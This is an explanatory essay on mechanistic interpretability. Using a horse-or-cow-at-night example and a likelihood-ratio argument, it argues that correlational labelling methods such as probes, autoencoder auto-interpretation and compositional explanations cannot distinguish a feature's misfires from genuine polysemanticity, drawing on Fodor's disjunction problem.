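# Why correlation cannot tell a mistaken feature from a polysemantic one in a neural network

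## How do researchers decide what a direction inside a network stands for?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. No programmer specifies what these intermediate numbers should mean. They result from training, which adjusts the network's internal settings, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs and what its intermediate numbers stand for.

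Researchers often label a quantity inside the network by looking at the inputs that make it high. If pictures of horses make it high, for instance, they may call it "horse". But suppose some pictures of cows at night make it high too. Thequantity may be a horse feature that mistakenly responds to cows at night, or it may stand for "horse or cow at night". The same pictures make it high under both interpretations, but its response to the cows is an error only under the first. Whether a labelling method can distinguish the two depends on what information it uses and what it computes.

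### Activations, directions and firing

For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. A layer with 512 units computes 512 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in the same space. An input's reading on a direction is the dot product of the activation and the direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 on the direction (2, 0). A single unit, or neuron, corresponds to a direction with a 1 in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else.

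Readings vary in size, so a researcher who wants to count firings has to choose a threshold and treat every reading above it as one. The choice is partly convention. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) set the threshold for each neuron of an image network at the level that only 0.5% of its readings exceed. For a network that compares sentences, they set it at zero.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Here a feature is always the thing inside the network, a direction or unit that people take to stand for something,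 and its content is what it stands for. A misfire occurs when a feature fires when its content is absent, and a miss occurs when it doesn't fire when its content is present. Neither word applies until somebody has settled what the content is. The paper lists several things that might settle it: a vector's relation to inputs, to the system's behaviour, to the training examples, or to other representations. The labelling methods below rely overwhelmingly on inputs.

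A feature is monosemantic if it stands for one thing and polysemantic if it stands for two or more unrelated things. Many single neurons look polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition. A layer has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has units, and a network that deals with the whole web plausibly needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores the extra features along directions that are almost perpendicular. This works because most features are inactive on most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other. A single neuron then contributes to many features and seems to respond to unrelated things. Researchers observe polysemanticity, but superposition is only a hypothesis about its cause, and a neuron could look polysemantic for other reasons.

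### Directions from labelled examples

The oldest approach starts with the label. A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents horses collects pictures, marks each as horse or not, runs them through the network and records the activations. The researcher then trains a probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a probe as a simple function, typically linear, from a network's activations to some aspect of the data that a person can interpret. The usual linear version is logistic regression. Write **a** for the activation, **w** for a vector of the same length and b for a single number:

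P(horse | **a**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + b))

The formula squeezes the reading **w**·**a**, shifted by b, into a probability between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a horse and y = 0 for anything else, training moves **w** and b so as to lower the average over all pictures of

−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)],

a penalty that grows without limit as the probe becomes confident of the wrong answer. When training ends, **w** is the direction. P exceeds one half exactly when **w**·**a** exceeds −b, so −b is the threshold. The researcher then checks the probe on pictures that played no part in the training. The label that comes out is the one that went in: "horse" was on the table before anybody looked at an activation, and the probe adds only how well some direction can match it.

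The read-out must be simple because a sufficiently complicated function could compute the label itself. Li and colleagues observe that we would learn little about the network from the success of such a function. They also ask for a comparison with the raw input. If an equally simple function of the pixels or words predicts the label just as well, the network has not learned anything notable. Their classic example of a very simple read-out takes the value of a single neuron, the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. The network was trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and this neuron turned out to predict whether a review was favourable as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time.

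There is a cheaper way to get a direction out of the same labelled pictures, which is to subtract averages. Take a layer with only two units. Suppose that the horse pictures have the average activation (3, 1) and the other pictures (1, 1). The difference in means is

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

The horse average has a reading of 6 on this direction and the other average has a reading of 2, so the halfway threshold is 4, and the direction fires on any input whose first coordinate exceeds 2. The second coordinate has no effect because it is the same in both averages. The label "horse" was again supplied in advance. A new picture with the activation (2.5, 0) has a reading of 5, so the direction fires whether the picture shows a pony or a cow at night.

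### Scoring the fit

All these methods need a measure of how well a label fits a feature, and researchers use several. Suppose a feature labeled "horse" is tested on 1,000 pictures, 100 of them of horses. It fires on 90 of the horse pictures and 30 of the other 900, and doesn't fire on the remaining 10 horse pictures and 870 others.

| Score | What it measures | On the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pictures on which firing and label agree | (90 + 870) / 1,000 = 0.96 |
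| Precision | Share of the firings that are horses | 90 / 120 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the horses that produce a firing | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.82 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Pictures with both horse and firing, divided by pictures with either | 90 / 130 = 0.69 |
| Correlation | How far the two rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information | How much the firing reduces uncertainty about the label | 0.29 of a possible 0.47 bits |

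When a label is rare, accuracy overstates how well a feature matches it. A direction that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.90 here. Correlation has the advantage that it can use the raw readings, with no threshold. Pearson's version is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

The table uses "precision" and "recall" in the usual way for detectors, where the firing predicts the horse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as the predictor and the firing as the thing to predict, so its precision is the table's recall and vice versa. The field has made a similar reversal, from probes, which look for a direction to match a fixed label, to automatic labelling, which mostly looks for a label to match a fixed direction.

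Mutual information has a special standing because of an argument about what probing is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe is at bottom an instrument for estimating

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label, R the activation, H(T) the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) the uncertainty left once one knows the activation. (In the table R is only the yes-or-no firing.) Nobody knows the true second term. But a probe's average penalty on fresh data, the same quantity that logistic training lowers, estimates a number that is never smaller than H(T | R), and subtracting that number from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The better the probe, the tighter the bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should use the best probe available, however complicated, against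 the common advice to keep probes simple. They regard the old worry, whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task, as a false dichotomy: in terms of information there is no difference.

They point out that processing can lose information but cannot create it, so the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence did. In their experiments, BERT's activations yielded a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech than a control that identified the word and ignored its context in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better than the control in every language, but by at most 12%. If probing estimates mutual information, a good result shows that activations and labels are statistically related to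 some degree. A network can produce that result even if it uses the information for something else or doesn't use it at all.

Here, a labelling method is correlational if it assigns a feature's label based only on how the feature's readings vary with labelled or described inputs. Linear probes and differences in means are both correlational, whichever score the researcher uses.

### Labels that a language model writes

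Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, now a standard tool for large language models, turns the order round: it produces the directions first, without labels, and leaves the naming for later. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. An activation **h** of length D goes in, and the autoencoder computes a code **z** of length K, much greater than D, and from it a reconstruction **ĥ**:

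**z** = f(W_e **h** + b_e)  **ĥ** = g(W_d **z** + b_d)

Each entry of **z** is the value of one feature. The matching row of W_e computes that value, and the matching column of W_d, called the feature's decoder direction, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards an accurate **ĥ** and limits how many entries of **z** can be nonzero at once, while the original network stays frozen. Researchers hope this will separate features that the network holds in superposition. Some current dictionaries have 262,000 features for a single layer, far too many to name by hand.

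So researchers hand the naming to another language model. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach for single neurons in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic carried it over to sparse autoencoders in the same year. *DLM-Scope* (2026) follows the protocol in its present form, for a 7-billion-parameter model called Dream:

1. Run 5 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) through the model in windows of 128, and record where each feature fires.
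2. Show a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, the windows around the feature's strongest firings, with the active passages marked, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Show the judge unmarked windows, some with firings and some drawn at random, and have it pick out, from the explanation alone, those on which the feature should fire.
4. Score the explanation by the share of windows on which the judge's picks agree with the actual firings.

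The procedure produces an English phrase and an accuracy score. Bills and colleagues instead had the judge predict the strength of each activation, and used the correlation between predicted and actual values as the score. Either way, the explanation scores lower if the feature fires on a window of text that the explanation does not cover. The protocol cannot count that firing as the feature's mistake, because it treats the feature's firings as the correct answers.

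A score can also fail to pick the label that best matches the firings. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 scores through two sanity checks. In the first, they made a correct label too narrow by deleting half of its positive cases at random. In the second, they made it too broad by adding random positive cases until it had twice as many. A sound score should drop in both checks. Only five did: correlation, cosine similarity (the dot product of two lists, scaled to remove their lengths), the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU. Accuracy failed, mostly because it depends on the many inputs with neither the concept nor a firing. Correlation also failed when the researchers computed it on a sample drawn half from the strongest firings, as Bills, Bricken and their colleagues had, because such a sample contains too few of the cases that would show a label is too broad.

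One example is a neuron that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every firing fits the label "animal", and every dog makes the neuron fire, so "animal" and "dog" each get a perfect mark on one of the two one-sided scores. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1. IoU is therefore a better way for researchers to choose between labels such as "animal" and "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues divide failed explanations into those whose label is too generic and those whose label is too specific. They adopt a popular model of polysemanticity in which a neuron's activation is an OR of several concepts, so a label that names only one of those concepts counts as too specific. If a horse feature also fires on cows at night, then under this scheme its label needs widening. The scheme leaves out the possibility that the label is right and the firing is wrong. That is reasonable, since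 its stated goal is a readable approximation of the function from inputs to activations. Someone who wants to know what the feature stands for has a different goal and may need a different standard.

### Labels built from AND, OR and NOT

A computer can widen a label systematically. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, matched each neuron of an image network with the one annotated concept that best overlapped its activations. Mu and Andreas extended the procedure to logical combinations of concepts, and their method shows clearly how a disjunctive label ("X or Y") arises.

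"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network that other researchers had trained to recognise scenes. It uses a separate set of photographs in which human annotators had already outlined 1,105 concepts, so each concept has a mask. To make a mask for each unit, it stretches the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph and keeps the pixels where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% across all the photographs. The search computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's mask with each concept's mask and keeps the ten best concepts. It then joins each of those with every other concept through AND, OR and AND NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats this until the formulas contain ten concepts. The resulting labels look like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

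Longer formulas fit better. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised the score to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields. Few people would object to that correction, because the unit responds to sports grounds and "bullring" was too narrow.

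The search readily adds alternatives to a label because of how the score is calculated. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) rewrites IoU as the number of firings that the label captures, divided by the number of all firings plus the "extras", the places where the label applies but the neuron does not fire. Adding an OR term that doesn't overlap with the existing label adds some captured firings, i, and some extras, e, and the score goes up whenever i/e is greater than the current IoU. In the example of the thousand pictures, the label "horse" has an IoU of 90/130, or 0.69. Suppose that the 30 stray firings are all cows at night, out of 40 such cows in the set. Adding "or cow at night" then captures 30 more firings and adds 10 extras. Since 30/10 is well above 0.69, the score rises to 120/140, or 0.86, and the search keeps the longer label.

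At the scores real neurons get, an added alternative can be much less accurate and still improve the fit. For a unit that scores 0.059, the mean for single concepts, an alternative helps even if it adds sixteen wrong pixels for every right one. The search is therefore almost bound to produce disjunctions, so finding one is only weak evidence that the neuron represents a disjunction.

Mu and Andreas also checked the formulas by hand. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful units had formulas that look like a jumble until one sees the pictures. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the annotators had no category. So a disjunctive label may describe a feature with several contents,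 or it may approximate a single content missing from the annotators' list. The researchers also allowed that a unit might fire by mistake. Much of the units' firing matched no formula, and they listed "neuron misclassifications" among the likely causes, along with noise and missing concepts, but had no test for misclassification. Whether the search includes a firing in the label or leaves it unexplained depends on which other concepts the annotators happened to outline.

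Later work has improved the search without changing its aim. The keep-the-best-ten procedure, called beam search, can miss the formula with the highest IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin devised an algorithm that provably finds it, and discovered that when the annotated concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best available. If a disjunctive label fits the firings better than "horse", their algorithm will find it.

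### Several labels for one feature

Logical labels need annotated data, which is scarce for language models. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to free text. They objected that automatic labelling assumes one concept per feature, and their method, PRISM, gives each feature five descriptions.

For each feature, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of its activations, spread evenly across that range so that the strongest don't dominate. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. For each group, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) receives the 20 excerpts with the highest activation, with the active words in brackets, and summarizes their common theme. PRISM then computes two kinds of score. The polysemanticity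 score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, so it is low when they differ. To compute the description score, a language model writes ten new texts that fit each description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The AUC is the probability that a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, so 0.5 is chance level. A second measure, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the average activations on the two sets of texts.

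One of the PRISM paper's featured examples is a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI's researchers had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it range from quantities and time periods to indefinite articles.

| Features | Earlier method | PRISM, mean of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
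| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The table gives AUC values. The last column counts only the best of PRISM's five descriptions, and the best of five attempts will beat a single attempt even if the descriptions are no better on average. Kopf and colleagues present this column as PRISM's advantage, and its figures for neurons look impressive. But PRISM's descriptions are no better on average, scoring 0.65 against 0.64 in the most favourable case and below the earlier method in the other three. The mean seems more relevant to a claim that a feature has several contents, since each alleged content should raise the activation by itself. On Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, even PRISM's best description scores below the earlier method.

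PRISM adapts its scores from an earlier framework, CoSy. Oikarinen and colleagues found that CoSy's two measures fail the check for labels that are too narrow. A score that hardly penalises narrowness favours a method that splits one broad label into five narrow ones. Consistent with this reading, using more clusters improved the best description but worsened the average.

The study's comparison with human ratings is more reassuring, but it cannot distinguish a polysemantic feature from a mistaken one. Seven people labeled the clusters for eight features and rated how similar the labels were. Their ratings broadly tracked PRISM's polysemanticity score (0.40 against 0.38 for one polysemantic neuron). However, these ratings only measure whether the groups of excerpts resemble one another, and a horse feature that mistakenly fires on cows in the dark would also produce dissimilar groups. PRISM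 always divides a feature's strong firings into five groups and describes each one. It has no step for setting a group aside as the feature's mistakes, so it would add a description for the night-time cows and count the resulting low similarity score as polysemanticity.

### Labelling in 2026

Dissatisfaction with labels based on firing records has grown. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that such labels describe what a feature's activation examples have in common "rather than what the feature itself represents". They train a language model to label a feature from its decoder direction instead of from example text. They scale the direction to the size of the surrounding activations and add it to the model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt that calls for an explanation. The model then writes the label.

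The training still depends on firing records. To teach the model which words go with which direction, Meng and colleagues used up to 48,000 pairs of directions and explanations for each autoencoder from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. People or programs had inferred those explanations from the texts that activate each feature most, and a filter kept only explanations that fit their examples well. The test also depends on firing records, because a judge model decides whether the new label agrees with the catalogue's label for a feature outside the training set. For the largest model, at an early layer, the labels agreed for 56.1% of 1,000 features with high-quality reference labels. At a late layer of the same model, the best figure was 24.5%, and for the smallest model, agreement was at most about 17% on comparable sets.

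Recovering half of the catalogue from geometry alone is a considerable achievement, and it suggests that related directions have related labels. But it provides less evidence about what a direction stands for than the motivation implies. If the catalogue's explanations list everything that makes a feature fire, the model learns to produce the same kind of list without seeing any activation examples. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that because the references come from activation examples, agreement with them does not establish that a label is correct.

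*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of language models that split computation among specialised subnetworks, gives the labelling model more information. For each feature, the model receives the five strongest contexts and five more drawn at random from the remaining firings. The study includes random contexts because the strongest tend to be near-copies, which can lead the model to name a surface pattern. The model also receives the feature's layer and its "logit effects", meaning the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A feature that mainly affects the output gets a label of the form "Say X".

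Because the label now depends partly on what the feature does downstream, the pipeline no longer fits the strict definition of a correlational method. Researchers seek the same kind of evidence more directly through patching and steering, in which they change activations by hand. If a feature's firing on a cow at night pushes the model towards the word "horse", a list of the inputs that make the feature fire would not show that effect.

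## Why can correlation not separate a mistaken horse feature from a horse-or-cow feature?

Philosophers met this difficulty before anyone was labelling directions in neural networks. They wanted to explain in purely physical terms how a thought can be about something, and they began with the idea that a thought might be about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and to Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske replaced bare causation with information, by which he meant a kind of correlation that holds by natural law. His theory therefore resembles correlational labelling quite closely, since both identify what a state means by finding what it reliably occurs with.

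### Fodor's disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor favoured causal theories himself, but he thought they had a serious problem with error. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, set it out roughly as follows (Stampe and Dretske worked at the University of Wisconsin):

1. A mental symbol R normally occurs when situation S obtains, so the theory gives R the content S.
2. Now and then R occurs without S. Fodor calls these occurrences "wild", and they ought to be the errors.
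3. Something must bring about the wild occurrences. Call it T.
4. R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone or T alone.
5. If correlation fixes content, then R means "S or T", and an R that occurs because of T is true.

Fodor attributes the disappearance of the error to a "principle of charity" in causal theories, which interprets a symbol as representing whatever it correlates with best. The best correlate leaves the fewest exceptions, so the rule favours interpretations on which the symbol is rarely wrong.

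The argument became known as the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, note that Dretske had discussed its essence in 1983, before Fodor popularised it, and they give it a precise form. Let X and Y be two situations that never occur together, such as a dog's being there and a distant fox's being there, and suppose that a belief state sometimes occurs with each. The candidates for its content are X, Y and "X or Y". A theory handles the disjunction problem if there is at least one case of this kind in which it selects X. Roche and Sober don't mind if a theory finds a few states that are never false. They object to a theory on which no state could ever be false. (They keep this apart from the distality problem, which is why the state should be about the dog and not about the dog's image on the retina.)

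Fodor named the simplest view of this type the "crude causal theory" in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. According to his definition, which Robert Cummins quotes in the chapter *Covariance II*, a symbol expresses a property if, as a matter of natural law, all instances of the property cause the symbol and only those instances do. A horse symbol that occurs in response to a cow violates the "only" condition, and a horse that fails to produce the symbol violates the "all" condition. The counterparts in neural networks are misfires and misses, respectively.

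In a 1987 passage that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor also said that a better theory would have to distinguish symbols with the content "A or B" from symbols with the content A that are false when B produces them. Both A and B can produce either kind. A researcher looking at a horse direction that also fires on cows at night needs this distinction.

### The same problem for activation vectors

In April 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought the problem to interpretability researchers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. They begin by observing that interpretability researchers ask what activations and weights represent, just as philosophers ask what a collection of atoms represents.

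Petersen's main example is the "Halle Berry neuron", a cell in the human brain that supposedly responds to pictures of the actress. Suppose a picture of an impersonator raises its activity just as a real one does. A theory that relies on mutual information then seems forced to say that the neuron means "Halle Berry or Halle Berry impersonator", whereas we would like to say that it mistakenly represents the picture as one of Halle Berry. In another example, which Petersen tentatively credits to Fodor, somebody sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. The resulting activity correlates with horses and with cows at night, and the thing outside really is a horse or a cow at night.

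Wentworth applies the example to an image generator that works by removing noise. When it receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, its horse vector becomes active, so it fills in the picture as a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved might miss the true horse vector because it doesn't fit that condition. Or they might find it and conclude that it is highly polysemantic, although all its apparent extra meanings come from the network's mistakes. Wentworth concludes that "correlative methods don't address misrepresentation at all", and that most interpretability methods are correlative. He and Petersen suggest looking for the missing standard of correctness in a vector's function, meaning what training selected it for.

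The dialogue argues from a hypothetical case, which Wentworth calls a likely oversimplification, and doesn't identify a vector in any actual network that researchers have mislabelled in this way. The horse-or-cow reading may be as natural as the mistaken-horse reading. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that mean things like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training rewards the output of the whole network and doesn't require each component to stand for something that has an English name.

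### Ten thousand images

An invented example will make the problem exact. A researcher runs 10,000 images through a network and records whether a certain direction fires.

| Images | Number | Firings | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Cows at night | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Everything else | 8,800 | 88 | 0.01 |

There are 1,218 firings in all. The researcher scores two labels against them.

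| Score | "Horse" | "Horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 950 / 1,218 = 0.78 | 1,130 / 1,218 = 0.93 |
| Recall | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 | 1,130 / 1,200 = 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Mutual information | 0.33 bits | 0.42 bits |

The disjunctive label, "horse or cow at night", loses a little recall because the direction fails to fire on 20 of the cows, but it scores clearly better on every other measure. Anyone who assigns labels by F1, correlation or mutual information will therefore choose it.

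But a researcher who had trained a probe for horses and ended up with this same direction would count the 180 night cows that make it fire as false alarms, and would say it was correct not to fire on the other 20. Under the disjunctive label, the 180 firings are correct and the other 20 cows are misses. The two researchers therefore disagree about all 200 night cows while agreeing on every number in both tables. Nothing in the record shows whether the label or the firings are wrong.

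### Two accounts with the same likelihood

The likelihood ratio is a standard test of whether the record favours one interpretation in a way that these scores miss. To compute it, we write each hypothesis as a probability model and divide the probability of the observed data under one model by their probability under the other. A ratio far from 1 means that the data favour one hypothesis over the other.

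| Images | Firing rate | If the content is "horse" | If the content is "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0.95 | Correct firings | Correct firings |
| Cows at night | 0.90 | Misfires | Correct firings |
| Everything else | 0.01 | Misfires | Misfires |

Call the interpretations the mistaken-horse account and the disjunctive account. On the mistaken-horse account the direction makes 318 errors: 268 misfires and 50 misses. On the disjunctive account it makes 158: 88 misfires and 70 misses. Yet both accounts have the same three firing rates. If we treat the images as independent of each other, the probability of the record on the mistaken-horse account is

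L = 0.95^950 × 0.05^50 × 0.90^180 × 0.10^20 × 0.01^88 × 0.99^8,712

and on the disjunctive account it is the same product. In general, if category c contains n_c images, of which k_c make the direction fire, and its firing rate is r_c, then

L = ∏ r_c^(k_c) × (1 − r_c)^(n_c − k_c),

where the product runs over the categories. The formula contains rates and counts. It contains no term for which firings are correct, and that is the only point on which the accounts differ. So the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for this data set and for any other. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A researcher who started out thinking the mistaken-horse account three times as likely as its rival should still think so after 10,000 images.

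More images don't help, since each new image multiplies both likelihoods by the same number. Finer categories don't help either. Suppose the researcher notices that 120 of the night cows stand in profile and that all of these make the direction fire, while only 60 of the other 80 do. Under both accounts, the single rate of 0.90 then becomes 1.00 for the cows in profile and 0.75 for the others, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. It stays at 1 even if every image is its own category. It also stays at 1 if the researcher drops the threshold and records exact readings, because each rate then becomes a distribution of readings that is the same under both accounts.

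Even if we photographed or generated more night cows and learned exactly how the direction responds to them, the response would fit both a mistaken horse feature and a horse-or-cow feature. Fodor's objection to Dretske shows why. Dretske held that a symbol's content depends on the correlations established while the subject is learning it. If a teacher makes sure that R occurs only with S during that period, then an R that T produces afterwards is an error. Fodor objected that if a T had turned up during the learning period, it would have produced an R then too. Dretske's lawlike notion of correlation requires us to include such hypothetical cases, and once we do, the training established a correlation with "S or T". The same applies to a network that never saw a night cow in training.

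Another commenter on the dialogue thought the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. If the candidates had included "looks like a horse at night", and not only real animals, the researchers would have found a label that fits, and the network would have made no mistake. The network does receive only pixels, but this suggestion adds a third candidate without giving a reason to prefer it. The direction would fire on the cow whether it meant "looks like a horse" and was correct or meant "horse" and was mistaken. The suggestion also leads towards the distality problem, since a direction that stands only for an appearance no longer stands for an animal.

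### What the derivation leaves open

A sceptic could object that the calculation assumes its conclusion by giving both accounts the same firing rates, when a real horse feature should fire less often on cows. Suppose a horse feature fires on 10% of night cows and a horse-or-cow feature on 90%. Then each night cow on which the direction fires favours the horse-or-cow account by 9 to 1, and each one on which it does not fire favours the mistaken-horse account by 9 to 1. With 180 of the first and 20 of the second, the combined odds are 9^160 to 1 for the horse-or-cow account.

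The ratio is that large only if we assume that horse features seldom mistake night cows for horses. If the network never had to tell the two apart, a horse feature might well fire on 90% of night cows, and the ratio would return to 1. So the complaint is right that the firing record can favour one account once we add assumptions about how often features are mistaken. But we would need evidence for those assumptions, and we can't get it from the firing record of the disputed direction, because we can't count its errors until we know its content.

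Strictly, the derivation doesn't rule out "submarine" either, because a submarine feature that misfires on 95% of horses has the same likelihood as the other two. Nobody would take that label seriously, but rejecting it also requires an assumption, namely that a feature is right more often than it is wrong when it fires. This seems reasonable, at least as a starting point, and with it correlation eliminates submarines, bicycles and almost everything else in the dictionary. "Horse" survives, since 950 of the 1,218 firings are horses, and so does "horse or cow at night".

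Correlation is still useful. It narrows thousands of candidates down to a few, and the three rates are all someone needs to predict when the direction will fire. The derivation proves only that a record of which inputs make a feature fire is not enough to decide between the mistaken-horse account and the disjunctive one. Other evidence, such as what later layers do with the firing or how training shaped the direction, might have different probabilities on the two accounts and so help decide between them. One commenter proposed that the firing is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, such as a confident expectation of seeing a horse when somebody points a flashlight at the animal. Whether or not that is the right criterion, checking it requires looking at what happens after the direction fires.

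The derivation also doesn't show that there is always a fact about which label is correct. Some directions may have no determinate content, in which case neither label would be more accurate than the other and further evidence would not favor either one.

### What the scores respond to

We can't distinguish the two accounts from the record, but the disjunctive label scores clearly higher because the scores depend on how often the extra firing happens. Suppose only 10 of the 200 night cows make the direction fire, and everything else in the example stays the same. "Horse" now has an F1 of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.92, while "horse or cow at night" has an F1 of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.84. The search would return "horse" and leave the ten cows as errors.

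The switch follows a rule like the one for IoU. Adding a category to the label raises F1 exactly when the fraction of that category's images that make the direction fire is greater than half the existing label's F1. In this example, if 89 images of cows at night make the direction fire, the best label is "horse" and all 89 firings count as mistakes. If one more does, the best label becomes "horse or cow at night", and all 90 firings count as correct. It is hard to believe that one more cow image could change what the direction means.

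The rule can go wrong in either direction. A horse feature that almost always responds to cows at night will get the disjunctive label, while a feature that stands for horses and night cows, but responds poorly to the cows, will get the label "horse". Cummins makes a related point against the crude causal theory in *Covariance II*. A person can misrepresent things systematically, for example by regularly taking shrews for mice, and a theory that derives content from reliable causes cannot account for this. Labelling by best fit does allow for some errors. It even passes Roche and Sober's test, which requires only one case where the answer is "horse", and the version with ten cows is such a case. But it can identify a mistake only if the feature seldom makes it, and the mistakes that a safety researcher would most want to know about may well be regular.

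Even the rare errors count as errors only because the categories are coarse. Suppose the ten cows are the only ones in the set that stand in profile with their horns hidden. The label "horse or cow at night in profile with hidden horns" then covers all ten firings and adds no misses, so F1 rises slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933, and those firings again no longer count as errors. Cummins observes that an unreliable cause can always be turned into a reliable one by describing the case in enough detail. In the extreme case, a label that lists the 1,048 images that make the direction fire has an F1 of 1, and the direction makes no errors under it.

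Researchers avoid such labels by limiting their length or by choosing from a fixed list of concepts. But then the number of errors a feature makes depends on how long a label the researcher chooses to allow.

### The mirror case of misses

The same problem arises when a feature fails to fire on things it should fire on. Fodor's crude theory requires all instances of a property to cause the symbol. Cummins explains that Fodor needs this demanding condition because the symbol's content would shrink without it. If some cats never cause the cat symbol, one could say that it means only the cats that do, perhaps the black-and-white ones.

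A different direction, for example, has no particular tendency to fire on cows. It fires on 665 of 700 images of horses in good light, but on only 30 of 300 in poor light. It also fires on 90 of 9,000 other images.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 695 / 785 = 0.89 | 695 / 1,000 = 0.70 | 0.78 |
| "Horse in good light" | 665 / 785 = 0.85 | 665 / 700 = 0.95 | 0.90 |

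A search for the best-fitting label will return "horse in good light". The 270 times the feature didn't fire on horses in the dark were misses under the label "horse", but they are correct under this one. The 30 times it did fire on those horses change from correct firings to misfires. As before, we can assign the same firing rates to both interpretations, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Most people would probably say that this direction stands for horses and often fails to respond to them in the dark, much as we often fail to see them. But it could stand only for well-lit horses, since a network might have a separate feature for dark, horse-shaped silhouettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same ambiguity when discussing the proposal that a state's content depends on what causes it under normal conditions. If only dogs produce a state when the light is good, the state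 could mean "dog" or "dog under good lighting". Testing only well-lit photographs would therefore exclude the horses that the direction doesn't respond to, without showing whether those failures to respond were mistakes.

### When different networks agree

One could try to settle the matter by comparing the network with a second one. If two networks with different designs and training data organise their inputs in the same way, perhaps both have picked up on something real. Huh and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They reported that the internal representations of larger and more capable models resemble each other more closely, even between image models and text models, and proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

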